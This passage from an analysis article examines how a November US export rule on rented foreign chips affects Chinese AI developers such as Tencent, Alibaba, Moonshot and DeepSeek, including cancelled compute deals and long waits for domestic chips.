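The largest firms warned investors within days. Lau warned on Tencent's earnings call on 18 November that a future generation of Hunyuan might be delayed. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres, Kok and colleagues report.

Both statements are more believable than the reassurances of 2023 because the executives were admitting a problem. They may have had other motives, since a US rule is a convenient excuse for a late model or lower spending. But two of China's biggest early buyers probably did depend on rented chips for part of their plans.

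ByteDance made no comparable statement, but bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve the company. Benjamin Ho, the Maybank strategist, also said that at least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. These chips were still on order, so the immediate effect was to limit growth rather than reduce the compute already in use.

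Moonshot also dropped a $150 million agreement for access to Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia in the week the rule came out, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that sum would have paid for about 4,300 chips for a year. If they were B300s, they would have matched nearly 11,000 H100s in computing power, more than three times High-Flyer's original A100 cluster and well over the new threshold. Moonshot reportedly expected slower releases if it lost its foreign chips.

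A $150 million contract is large for a start-up but small for Tencent, which had capital spending of 13 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) in one weak quarter of 2025. Both lost foreign computing capacity because of the rule, but Tencent still has its own data centres full of chips.

It is too early to see any of this in the models. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Raschka's ranking on 3 December, two weeks after the rule took effect, but Moonshot had trained it months before. If the rule hurts Moonshot more than its richer rivals, that will show in the 2027 models.

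### The queue for domestic chips and renting from rivals

With less to rent abroad, Chinese firms have turned to domestic chips, which are in short supply. Ho told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was already running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, so Chinese makers would have to more than double their sales to replace it, even if demand did not grow.

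The November rule may also lengthen the wait for domestic chips, because it gives chip designers in China and other restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made by foreign factories. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were already moving money from Nvidia chips to domestic ones, so DeepSeek is waiting alongside companies that can place much larger orders.

DeepSeek's wait does not fit the early-stock view well. No Chinese AI developer is better known for buying early, and DeepSeek had more experience with large Nvidia clusters than almost any rival. Neither the early purchases nor the experience seems to have given it priority for Chinese chips. Its A100s and H800s still work, but the A100s are now four to five years old and the H800s at least three, and the company needs new hardware like everyone else.

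Start-ups also have the problem that the firms with spare chips in China are mostly their competitors. Ho, who expects a fierce fight over domestic compute, considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most exposed for this reason. Zhipu is probably in a similar position. Both Zhipu and MiniMax described computing services from other companies as a major cost in their listing documents, and Zhipu is further handicapped by being on the Entity List.

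A start-up may be able to rent computing capacity from a rival, as Moonshot has from Alibaba. Alibaba has a financial interest in Moonshot's success and, like any cloud company, earns money from every customer. But that arrangement began when Alibaba could still expand abroad. Tencent put its own models ahead of its cloud customers when chips were short in 2025, and there is little reason to expect Alibaba or ByteDance to act differently when both have lost foreign capacity. A start-up would get whatever capacity remained after the provider had trained its own models and served its own users, at a price the provider set.

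Chips bought before the old deadlines could regain some value under these conditions. The November rule does not apply to the 1.4 million H20s that had reached China by April 2025. A firm that owns many of them can use them to run its chatbot in China and save any licensed foreign capacity for training, while a firm that owns none has to find other chips for both tasks.

More money may not solve the latecomers' shortage of chips. Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, according to Stan, and could soon be much richer than when it trained Kimi K3. Export controls would still stop it from buying chips it could afford, the problem Liang Wenfeng described at DeepSeek in 2024.
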